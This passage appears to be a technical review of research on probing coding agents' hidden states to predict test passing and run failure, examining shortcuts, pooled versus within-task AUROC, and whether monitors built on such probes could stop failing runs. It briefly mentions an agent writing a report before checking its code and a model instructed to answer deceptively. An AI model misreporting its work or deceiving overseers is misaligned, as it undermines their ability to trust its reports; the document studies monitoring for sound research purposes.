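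The probes for passing tests did transfer between benchmarks. Qwen's best probe from SWE-bench Verified scored 0.77 on SWE-bench Pro without retraining, compared with 0.83 for a probe trained on Pro. Qwen's probe from Pro scored 0.78 on Verified. Laguna's probes scored 0.65 and 0.67 when transferred, compared with 0.73 on their own benchmarks. The probes therefore don't rely mainly on the peculiarities of one benchmark, but they could still rely on something common to all bug-fixing runs.

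### Other ways to predict the label

A probe could predict some of the labels correctly by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet, without any information about the quality of the code. Each task starts from a program with an unresolved problem, which fails the benchmark's tests by design, so every state before the first edit has the label 0 for full correctness.

Suppose that 40 of 100 hidden states come from before the first edit and 60 come from after it, and that 30 of the later ones, and none of the earlier ones, belong to passing programs. That makes 30 positive and 70 negative states, or 2,100 positive-negative pairs. A classifier that detects only whether an edit has happened correctly ranks the 30 × 40 = 1,200 pairs with an early negative. It gives both states the same score in the other 900 pairs, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. Its AUROC is therefore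 (1,200 + 450)/2,100, or about 0.79.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how high a classifier could score by using the shortcut. The score also rises when the agent succeeds more often. If 30% of the later states belonged to passing programs, the same classifier would score 0.74, and if 70% did, 0.84. Silva and colleagues conclude from Qwen's higher scores that it encodes program properties more strongly than Laguna. If Qwen's edits passed more often, that could explain part of the gap in scores.

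The hidden states seem to contain enough information for such shortcuts. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found that states from the same collection of runs strongly encode run length and the identity of the repository. Silva and colleagues report only a shuffled-label control, which cannot detect these shortcuts. A stricter version would shuffle labels only among states on the same side of the first edit, much as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shuffles them only within a position. That paper also uses a control in which all states at one position share a fixed random label. A probe can learn those labels only by recovering the position, so its score measures how well a probe can do using position alone.

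A probe could also be relying on test output. After an edit, an agent often runs some tests, and the harness adds the output to the prompt. The agent can't see the benchmark's own tests, but the tests it can run will often have the same result. On later tokens, a probe might detect that the last output contained no failures, or that the agent has just written that everything works. Silva and colleagues define a latent program representation as one captured independently of the text the agent has written or will write, but their experiment doesn't separate such a representation from that text.

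A state that depends on test output could still be part of a belief, since people also find out whether their code works by running it. But a monitor that recovers only the last test result provides no information beyond what is in the log. The most informative tokens are those between an edit and the first command that runs the new code, when the prompt contains the edit but no result for it. The agent in the database case wrote its report in this situation. Silva and colleagues pool all generated tokens, so their scores don't show how well the probes work on these tokens.

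### Predicting the program 25 steps ahead

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the program's label k steps later, with a separate probe for each value of k up to 50. They left out the last 50 steps of every run so that all the probes used the same states. This limited the analysis to runs of at least 50 steps, a little over half of the total.

For Laguna on SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC for passing the tests fell from about 0.77 at k = 0 to 0.55 at k = 25. On SWE-bench Pro it fell from about 0.82 to 0.65. Both then levelled off, reaching about 0.52 and 0.60 at k = 50. Silva and colleagues call roughly the first 25 steps the agent's "latent programming horizon" and conclude that the agent anticipates programs it has not yet written. This is plausible, since earlier work they cite found information about future moves in the activations of networks that play chess and Sokoban,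 a box-pushing puzzle.

However, the label 25 steps later belongs to the most recent edit at that point, so if the agent has made no edit in the meantime, it is the label the program already has. The median run in the full dataset has 52 steps and only two edits. The label may also stay the same after an edit. For example, in a run that never reaches a passing version, the label for full correctness is 0 at every step.

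A small example shows how much this persistence can contribute. Take 100 states, half of them from programs that currently pass, and suppose that 80% of the labels are the same 25 steps later:

| | Passes 25 steps later | Fails 25 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Passes now | 40 | 10 |
| Fails now | 10 | 40 |

Suppose a probe detects the present label perfectly but has no other information about the future. It gives every state in the top row a score of 1 and every state in the bottom row a score of 0. Pairing each state that later passes with each state that later fails gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. The probe ranks 1,600 of them correctly and 100 wrongly, and it ties on 800. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the probe's AUROC for the future label is (1,600 + 400)/2,500 = 0.80.

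Real probes also make mistakes about the present. Let A₀ be a probe's AUROC for the present label, and m the share of labels that are the same k steps later. If passes and failures are equally common at both times, and the probe's scores depend only on the present label, its AUROC for the later label is

A_k = 0.5 + (2m − 1)(A₀ − 0.5)

With Laguna's 0.82 on SWE-bench Pro and m = 0.8, this gives 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.32, or about 0.69, which is higher than the 0.65 that Silva and colleagues measured at 25 steps. Only about 73% of the labels would have to stay the same to produce 0.65, and about 59% to produce 0.55 on SWE-bench Verified. These figures are rough because the real labels are not evenly balanced. Silva and colleagues don't report how often the labels change, or how well the present label alone predicts the later one.

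The shuffled-label control can't distinguish persistence from foresight, so their paper doesn't rule out persistence. Persistence would also produce the decline over the first 25 steps, because more labels change over a longer gap. The plateau after that looks more like the effect of something that stays constant throughout a run, such as the difficulty of the task, than the limit of how far ahead the agent plans.

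A better test would use only states from programs that currently fail, and check whether the probe ranks states whose programs pass 25 steps later above the rest. All of these states would have the same present label, so persistence alone would give an AUROC of 0.5. The test would also have to compare runs of the same task, to rule out differences in difficulty. Over fewer steps, the probe quite likely can anticipate some results, because agents often describe an edit in their reasoning before they make it. But then the plan is already in the text, and the probe may only be recovering it.

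Silva and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes don't establish that the agent uses the decoded information when it chooses its next action. They leave testing this, by changing the activations along a probe's direction and observing the agent's edits, to future work. *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* does report that a similar intervention changed how often small models wrote passing code.

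### Predicting correctness before any code exists

If a probe reads the hidden state before the model has written anything, test output and earlier edits can't explain its score. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, gave 444 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass. Its mean AUROC was 0.881 over 50 splits of the data.

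Long problem statements might tend to describe hard problems, so the probe could have been measuring length. Di Cicco tested this with residualisation, a way of removing a known confound by regression. For each of the 2,560 entries in the hidden state, the method fits a straight line that predicts the entry from the prompt's length L, and then subtracts the prediction:

r_d = h_d − (α_d + β_d·L)

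Here h_d is entry number d, α_d and β_d are the intercept and slope of its line, and r_d is the residual. If the line for one entry is 0.1 + 0.002·L, it predicts 1.1 for a prompt of 500 tokens, so an entry of 1.4 has a residual of 0.3. In the data used for the fit, the residuals have no linear relationship with length.

A probe trained on the residuals still had an AUROC of 0.842. For a classifier that used only prompt length, Di Cicco's abstract gives 0.657, while a table in the paper gives 0.754. The probe's AUROC is clearly higher than both, so length is not the main explanation.

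However, residualisation removes only measured confounds, and in this form only their linear effects. It can also remove too much. If the model represents difficulty, and hard problems have long descriptions, subtracting the effect of length also removes some of the difficulty signal.

In Di Cicco's second experiment, a model whose first attempt failed saw its code and the error output and tried again. Di Cicco measured how the hidden state changed between the two attempts in 236 cases, 128 of which ended in a successful repair. The average change in successful cases differed from the average change in failed cases by a vector of length 9.76. In 1,000 random shuffles of the success and failure labels, the length never exceeded 6.58, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

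But the failed first attempts that the model went on to repair were also shorter, averaging 189 tokens compared with 291, and produced different kinds of errors. After Di Cicco residualised the changes against these properties and the growth in prompt length, the difference shrank to 3.72 and was no longer statistically significant. Di Cicco treats the original difference as a correlate of successful repair that mostly reflects the contents of the repair prompt. In the abstract, Di Cicco is more cautious and calls the question unanswerable because there were too few successful repairs. A signal that beats shuffled labels can disappear after controlling for the right property, which is a reason to want similar controls for the results on coding agents.

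The result from before the first attempt survived its control, but it can't be a belief about the code, because no code had been written yet. It also can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. Every attempt at a problem starts from the same prompt, and therefore from essentially the same hidden state, so the probe gives them all the same score and its within-task AUROC would be 0.5. The 0.881 comes entirely from comparing different problems. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that any study with one attempt per problem compares only different problems, so difficulty alone could produce any score, however high. Bulut recommends comparing such probes with a classifier that sees only the question.

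Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, made that comparison on LiveCodeBench, predicting whether at least one of five attempts would pass. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a probe on the activations before generation had an AUROC of 0.91. A classifier that used only weighted word counts from the problem statement reached 0.86, and one that used only length reached 0.64. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word-count classifier did slightly better than the probe (0.83 compared with 0.81). Prompt length is therefore a weak baseline for this benchmark, and much of what such a probe detects may be the problem's topic and vocabulary.

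There is some evidence that the activations contain more than a general impression of difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that probe estimates correlate at up to 0.88 with human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics. But when Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on a model's own results in mathematics, the probes predicted its failures better than human ratings did. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that models encode a separate, model-specific kind of difficulty. If so, Di Cicco's probe may have found something like a forecast of the model's own performance, which would be a belief about itself if it also met the other criteria.

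The comparison with human ratings doesn't show whether the model represents its own abilities, because a probe trained on one model's results learns which problems that model fails either way. The word-count classifier learns the same thing from the text. A more direct test would predict one model's results from another model's activations. If the other model's activations worked just as well, the signal would reflect the problem rather than the model's prediction of its own performance.

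The signal was also weaker in a more capable model. The probes' AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved more than three quarters of the LiveCodeBench problems. In mathematics, when the researchers raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy increased from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One explanation is that success depends more on the reasoning that follows the prompt, which a probe on the last prompt token cannot read.

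## Telling a failing run from a hard task

Premise 2 requires a probe to track a fact about the current run, not just the difficulty of the task. Several 2026 studies tested this by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task.

### Pooled and within-task AUROC

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks from the code of Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times and solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the runs themselves and gives each run its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for django-10914 and 0.9 for django-10973.

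The 20 runs include ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs:

| Successful run from | Failed run from | Pairs | Predictor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 9 × 9 = 81 | correct |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 9 × 1 = 9 | tied |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 1 × 9 = 9 | tied |
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 1 × 1 = 1 | wrong |

If ties count as half, the AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.50. The predictor separates the two tasks very well but gives no information about which attempt at a task will fail.

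The figure of 0.90 is a pooled AUROC, which compares successes and failures from the whole collection of runs. The within-task AUROC compares only runs of the same task by the same model. If task t has s_t successes and f_t failures, and A_t is the AUROC among its runs, then

A_within = Σ s_t·f_t·A_t / Σ s_t·f_t

Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails contribute no pairs.

The two measures are related in a simple way. Let N be the number of all success-failure pairs, and let w be the share of them in which both runs come from the same task. The predictor ranks w·N·A_within of the same-task pairs correctly, counting ties as half. If A_cross is the AUROC among the remaining pairs, it ranks (1 − w)·N·A_cross of those correctly. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

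A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross

In the Django example, w is 18/100 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, as before.

If an agent attempts T tasks equally often, w is at most 1/T, so it becomes very small when there are many tasks. For a given overall success rate, the number of same-task pairs is largest when every task has the same s successes and f failures. There are then T·s·f same-task pairs out of (T·s)·(T·f) in total, a share of 1/T.

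For 500 tasks the limit is 0.002. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that w was only 0.00068 in the Laguna-XS.2 runs on SWE-bench Verified that Silva and colleagues collected. If a probe went from guessing to perfect ranking within tasks while its ranking across tasks stayed the same, its pooled AUROC on these runs would rise by 0.00034. A probe that detected failing runs would also rank runs of different tasks better, so a high pooled AUROC is compatible with a run-level signal, but it is equally compatible with no such signal.

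### Predictors that never see the run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues applied this decomposition to four collections of repeated attempts. Three contain coding tasks, and the fourth, LiveClawBench, contains assistant tasks from ten domains. The last column gives the share of model-task combinations with at least one success and one failure.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Mixed outcomes |
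|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | three Llama-3 models | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 21.9% |
| Silva and colleagues' runs | 10,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40.6%, 34.8% |

Their main control is a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same model failed the same task. For the pooled score, they left out the run's own outcome so that it couldn't help predict itself. The oracle's pooled AUROC was 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. Its within-task AUROC must be 0.500, because for that score they gave all runs of a task the same failure rate.

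The oracle needs the outcomes of other attempts, so nobody could use it on a new task. A classifier that used only the issue text and the repository name did much worse, with a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a better predictor of difficulty, by Ge and colleagues, that reached 0.841 on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks from fixed properties of the task, and 0.786 from the problem statement alone. Silva and colleagues' best probes reached 0.83. The comparison is rough, since those probes predicted the state of the current program and not the final outcome, but it shows that a predictor can score this high without any information about the run.

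Pooled AUROC can even rank a predictor that uses no information from the run above predictors that do. On LiveClawBench, a predictor that used only the task's domain and the benchmark's own difficulty rating had a pooled AUROC of 0.826, while predictors that used information from the run scored between 0.732 and 0.752. Only the latter could have distinguished one attempt at a task from another, but their within-task AUROCs were close to chance, at 0.498 to 0.542.

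### When differences between runs appear

On the SWE-agent runs, predictors based on the text and the agent's behaviour, such as message lengths, errors and repeated actions, improved as they saw more of the run:

| Turns seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Short runs drop out of the later rows, which could have caused the increase. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

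On SWE-rebench there was no such increase. The within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from two turns to twenty, while the pooled AUROC was at least 0.660 throughout. This is probably because the model was stronger. Among the 17 models on LiveClawBench, more capable models had lower within-task AUROCs (a correlation of −0.66). The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Weak agents may fail in more visible ways, for example by repeating a command that doesn't work. The models also differ in other ways, so this is only an association.

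The training method might also have caused these predictors to miss a signal. A predictor trained on runs of many tasks can reduce its errors by learning which tasks are hard, and may never learn a weaker difference between attempts at the same task. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training a model only on differences between successful and failed runs of the same task. They also fine-tuned a small language model to predict failure from the text of the run. Their data contained 147,002 runs, and they made the main predictions after 20,000 tokens. By then, the agent had run tests in 88% of the active runs in their largest collection and had edited code in 33%.

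Both methods still had within-task AUROCs of about 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.51 for the fine-tuned model. The largest collection is the same set of SWE-rebench runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, so the two studies' agreement is based partly on the same data. The other 80,000 runs come from different combinations of model and harness.

### Hidden-state probes on repeated attempts

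Two runs could have similar text but different activations. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this on Silva and colleagues' runs of SWE-bench Verified. They cut each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the agent's turns, fed the recorded tokens back through the model, and took the last token's hidden state at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. For each combination of cutoff and layer, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the run would eventually succeed, then tested it on tasks that weren't in its training data.

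For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the average within-task AUROC was 0.509. One combination reached 0.551, which was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. For Laguna-XS.2, the average was 0.513, and no combination was significant.

A result this close to 0.5 could mean that there is no signal or that there is too little data to detect it. For Laguna, the standard error was 0.0193. A significant result at the usual 5% level has to be 1.96 standard errors from 0.5. For an 80% chance of obtaining one, the true value must be a further 0.84 standard errors away. The smallest value that the experiment could reliably detect was therefore

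0.5 + (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.0193 ≈ 0.554

A strong early signal is therefore unlikely, but a true value of 0.53 could easily have gone unnoticed. The Laguna result may also apply mainly to short runs, because the researchers excluded Laguna runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory. The median run in Silva and colleagues' full dataset is 36,000 tokens long.

By contrast, probes on these hidden states recovered run length with an R² of up to 0.98 and the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00, where 1 is perfect for both. For Laguna, a baseline that used only the number of tokens, its logarithm and the number of turns had a higher pooled AUROC than the best activation probe at all four cut-offs, by 0.03 to 0.09. Its within-task AUROC was about chance, at 0.502 to 0.503. After a fixed number of turns, the token count probably depends largely on how much text the task makes the agent read, which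 would be similar across attempts at the same task.

Bulut found the same pattern in mathematics, using 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at each of 128 problems. A probe on the hidden states after four generated tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare.

Bulut then made it impossible for the probe to profit from difficulty in training. From each hidden state he subtracted the average state for that problem:

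h′ = h − (average h over all attempts at the problem)

h′ contains only what differs between attempts. A probe trained on these differences was at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32. Three of the 22 problems accounted for most of the signal. In two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. So some attempts differ internally from early on, but the average effect is small, and the probe with the high pooled score had not detected it.

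### The current program and the final outcome

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' result doesn't refute Silva and colleagues' claim, because the two teams predicted different things. Silva and colleagues used tokens from the whole run to predict whether the current program passes its tests. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used a single token from the first ten turns to predict the run's final outcome. The median SWE-bench Verified run has 55 steps for Laguna and 39 for Qwen, and many agents will not have edited any code by turn ten.

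The final outcome may not be settled early in a run. If two runs are the same until step 30, when one agent happens to choose a worse fix, no probe at step 5 could tell them apart. Each agent could still have an accurate belief about its own code at step 40. A within-task AUROC of 0.5 early in a run is therefore evidence against early forecasts of failure, but not evidence that the agent has no view of the program it has written.

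However, Silva and colleagues' 0.83 is a pooled score, and neither team reports a within-task AUROC for the current program. The existing data would be enough to calculate one, because Laguna had both successes and failures on 203 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Qwen on 174. For each of these tasks, one could compare hidden states from passing and failing versions of the program, taken after the first edit and at similar points in the run. The probe would also have to beat predictors that use only the agent's behaviour, which reached a within-task AUROC of 0.656 for the final outcome when given complete runs.

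Such a test would still leave out tasks the agent never solves. The agent might accurately represent the faults in its code on those tasks, but researchers would have no passing version to compare with the failing ones. They could instead use partial correctness, a less demanding label used by Silva and colleagues.

### Probes that do predict failure

The best evidence for early failure signals comes from Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*. They placed a linear probe at each of the first six rounds of an agent's run and stopped the run if the probe's failure score passed a threshold. They set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded could finish. The agents used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and ran in TextCraft (a crafting game) and WebShop (a simulated online shop).

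For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the probe had an AUROC of 0.86 after one round, and the system saved 60.2% of the generated tokens. The activations were more useful than simple behavioural measures such as error messages and token probabilities. With a stricter target of 95%, the activation probe saved 42.2% of tokens on TextCraft, while the behavioural measures saved 24.8%. Adding those measures to the probe didn't improve it.

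Ruan and colleagues split their data by task, but they report only AUROCs pooled across tasks. TextCraft had 100 tasks with eight runs each, so comparisons within a task can make up at most 1% of the pairs used to compute its AUROC of 0.86. The token savings don't distinguish failing runs from hard tasks either, because a system can save many tokens by abandoning hard tasks. The comparison with behavioural measures has the same limitation, because those measures contain little information about what the task is. A classifier given only the task description would have been a better control.

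The WebShop results are harder to explain by difficulty alone. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC rose from 0.591 after the first round to 0.896 after the third. The task description was already in the prompt in the first round, so the probe was probably using something that happened later. That could be a mistake by the agent, which would be specific to the run. It could also be a page of search results showing that the product is hard to find, which might come up in other attempts at the task too. Since run-level signals seem to be stronger in weaker agents, part of the increase may well reflect a failing run rather than a hard task.

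*Goal-Drift Probes*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports even higher scores. Its probes used the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, to predict failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. Failing runs might be at later steps, so the researchers removed everything in the activations that was linearly related to the step number. The AUROC was still at least 0.939 at every layer. The probes also averaged 0.99 on types of task absent from their training data and scored 0.88 to 0.91 on separately collected runs.

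These checks make it unlikely that the probes only counted steps or memorised particular types of task. But none of the controls in the paper's abstract compares successful and failed runs of the same task. Tests on new types of task can't replace that comparison, because a probe that detects general difficulty could work on those too. The agent's task could be identified from the same activations with 83.4% balanced accuracy, so the probes had access to information about the task.

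The timing may explain part of the difference from the coding results. The score of 0.989 is for three steps before a failure, when the agent may already have lost track of its goal. Ruan and colleagues report 0.815 for their early probe in the same environment, with a model from the same family. In use, nobody knows in advance which step is three steps before a failure, so a monitor has to work equally well at every step.

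### Simple baselines for hidden states

A probe that must find where a single run went wrong cannot use task difficulty to do so, because every candidate point comes from the same attempt. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, set up such a test with the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They had the model continue incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from many points along each one. They defined the failing step as the first one from which the continuations' success rate stayed at or below 10% for the rest of the solution.

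They compared their probes with a rule that uses only the length of the solution. For a solution with L steps, the rule predicts the step

t = round(f·(L − 1))

where f is a single fraction fitted to other problems. The rule works fairly well because the failing step tends to come late, typically about 70% of the way through for the 4B model. With f = 0.7, for example, it would choose step 14 in a solution of 21 steps.

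For the 4B model, Subhnil and colleagues trained ten versions of a probe to predict the failing step and tested them on 2,289 solutions. None beat the length rule at predicting the failing step to within two steps. An average of five probes did beat it under one of two training schemes, so the hidden states probably contain a little more information than length alone. The labels were noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 continuations per point, which the researchers think may have hidden some of the signal.

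The advantage of hidden states was also small when the probes only had to predict whether the final answer was correct. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, while a classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model.

Another approach is to compare a probe with classifiers that see only the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested whether a model's hidden state just before it answers a factual question predicts if the answer will be right. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best question-only classifier. On obscure questions, it was 2.5 points less accurate than that classifier.

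Other results in the same paper show that this isn't true of every model or property. The hidden states were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer, with gains of 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, they improved predictions of correct answers by 21 to 25 points on two standard question sets. These gains are good evidence that hidden states contain information that simple features of the question don't. But each model answered each question only once, so the gains could still come from differences between questions.

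### How accurate a monitor must be to stop runs

An operator might accept a weak signal if acting on it saved enough computation. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. A policy chose which task to attempt next, drew one of that task's recorded runs, subtracted its tokens from the budget and received its outcome. The best policies used another model's success rates to decide which tasks were worth attempting. On 250 of Laguna's tasks, adding a monitor that could stop a run after five turns reduced the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2 on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. Policies that used the monitor without choosing tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer.

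They then simulated monitors of different quality. Stopping runs early began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55. A monitor that made more of its mistakes on hard tasks needed an AUROC of 0.90 or more. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens. When the budget is small, choosing tasks well probably leaves few failing runs to stop.

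Srinivasan and colleagues examined a different policy, in which the agent restarts the task after a monitor stops it. If an agent has 75,000 tokens and the monitor stops it at 20,000, the new attempt has only 55,000 left and has to explore the code again. Restarting the runs that the monitor scored lowest solved up to 1.98 percentage points more tasks than restarting the same number of runs at random. Almost all of this gain came from not restarting runs of easy tasks. Choosing between attempts at the same task contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points. In 216 of 224 configurations, letting every run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than either kind of restart.

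These thresholds apply to monitors that end a run, since a false alarm can stop a run that would have succeeded. A monitor that only flags the agent's report for a person to check could be useful at a lower accuracy, because a false alarm takes some of the reviewer's time but leaves the work intact.

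## Information an agent has and information it acts on

Premise 3 requires the model to use the decoded state when it acts, and a probe's score can't show whether it does. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous clinical cases from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1% of the hazardous cases. The paper describes this as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

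An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the share of hazards caught also depends on how alarming a case must be before the model mentions it. A model that ranked the cases almost perfectly but warned only about the worst ones could therefore produce both figures while using the information every time. To distinguish such a model from one that ignores what the probe finds, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the behaviour changes.

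### Why a model may ignore what a probe finds

The residual stream can contain copies of the prompt and intermediate results that no later layer reads. A probe has access to all of this, and fitting the probe gives weight to anything that predicts the label.

Suppose that two entries of a hidden state, a and b, are both about +1 when a program works and about −1 when it doesn't, and that later layers use only a. If both entries are equally noisy, a probe will weight them equally and compute a + b, so its weights won't show which entry the model uses. Setting either entry to 0 halves the probe's typical score, but only setting a to 0 changes what the model does.

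*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely their directions in the activations aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

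They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 to 54 features from the overlap changed 13% to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own output about five times as much as removing the overlap features did. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the difference in changed answers was smaller, at 10.5% for the overlap features and 5.9% for the probe-only features.

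The shared features' larger effect is unsurprising, since Tiwari and colleagues selected them partly for their influence on the output. The more informative result is that the model depended little on many of the features the probe weighted most heavily.

### What an intervention can show

The simplest intervention, steering, adds a vector to the hidden state:

h′ = h + α·v

Here v is often the average hidden state in cases where the model did something minus the average in cases where it didn't, and α sets the strength. Ablation removes a direction instead. If w has length 1, then

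h′ = h − (w·h)·w

leaves nothing along w. With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), for example, h′ is (0, 4). In activation patching, researchers replace hidden states in one run with those recorded in another. They can also edit the written reasoning and let the model compute new hidden states from the changed text.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) showed that hidden states can predict whether a model will call a tool, and that changing those states can reverse the decision. They trained probes on hidden states from before the first token of reasoning to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool or answer without one. The AUROC was above 0.90 on both benchmarks. They then added or subtracted the difference vector for the two choices. At the strongest settings, this reversed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark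 and whether they added or subtracted the vector. A vector of similar size from an unrelated set of true-or-false questions reversed no decisions.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. With the vector added, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

The control makes it unlikely that just any large enough disturbance would have had this effect. But although the vector was computed from hidden states before the reasoning, it was applied both while the model read the prompt and while it generated its response. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can influence the decision, not that the decision was fixed before the reasoning began. Steering can also push a model into states it never reaches by itself, so its success is weaker evidence about what normally drives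 the model. The direction also concerns an action, and an agent could have a strong tendency to run the tests without any belief about whether they will pass.

Negative results are harder to interpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a model along the direction that a probe used to identify its answer. As a check on the method, the researchers had required in advance that steering at the answer's own position change the answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they declared the experiment uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model used the information.

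An edit can fail even when the model uses the information. The edit may be too weak, or come after the layers that read the state. The information may be spread over many directions, of which the probe found only one. The model may also hold other copies. If researchers edit a single token at layer 20, later layers can still retrieve the original information from earlier tokens through attention. A failed edit is good evidence against use only if the same method has worked on something comparable in the same model and the edit reached all the copies.

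### The belief–action gap

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well an agent's actions fit its decoded beliefs. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text characters. At every step, the prompt showed the complete current grid and whether the agent had the key, but no history. The model reasoned in writing and then chose left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions across 200 runs.

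The researchers measured each decision twice, before and after the model reasoned. For the first measurement, they forced the model to choose an action immediately. Both measurements required a belief and a set of values.

Okcu and colleagues derived the agent's belief from probes on three tokens, either the last three of the prompt or the last three of the reasoning. Separate probes predicted the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, these probes gave a probability q(s) for each of the 142 possible states s. The position probe was a small neural network rather than a linear probe. The researchers tested all the probes on states absent from the probes' training data.

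The values came from the model's choices, by a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a number g(s) for every state such that the agent tends to move to states with high numbers. If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to from s, the method assumes that

Pr(a | s) = exp(g(T(s, a))) / Σ exp(g(T(s, a′)))

where the sum covers all four actions a′. It fits g to make the observed actions as probable as possible.

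The belief–action gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by taking its chosen action a instead of the action that is best under its decoded belief:

R = max over a′ of Σ q(s)·g(T(s, a′)) − Σ q(s)·g(T(s, a))

A gap of 0 means that the agent chose the best action given what the probes decoded. The agent can also lose value because it is uncertain about the state. Okcu and colleagues call this loss the value of perfect state information, I, which is the average gain from learning the true state before choosing. The total expected loss is R + I.

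Suppose an agent in a corridor can only go left or right. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the key being on its right and 0.2 to the key being on its left. Moving towards the key is worth 10 and moving away is worth 0, so going right has an expected value of 8 and going left has an expected value of 2. If the agent goes left, R is 8 − 2 = 6. If it knew where the key was, it could always get 10, so I is 10 − 8 = 2. The total loss is 6 + 2 = 8.

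These are the averages over all the decisions:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
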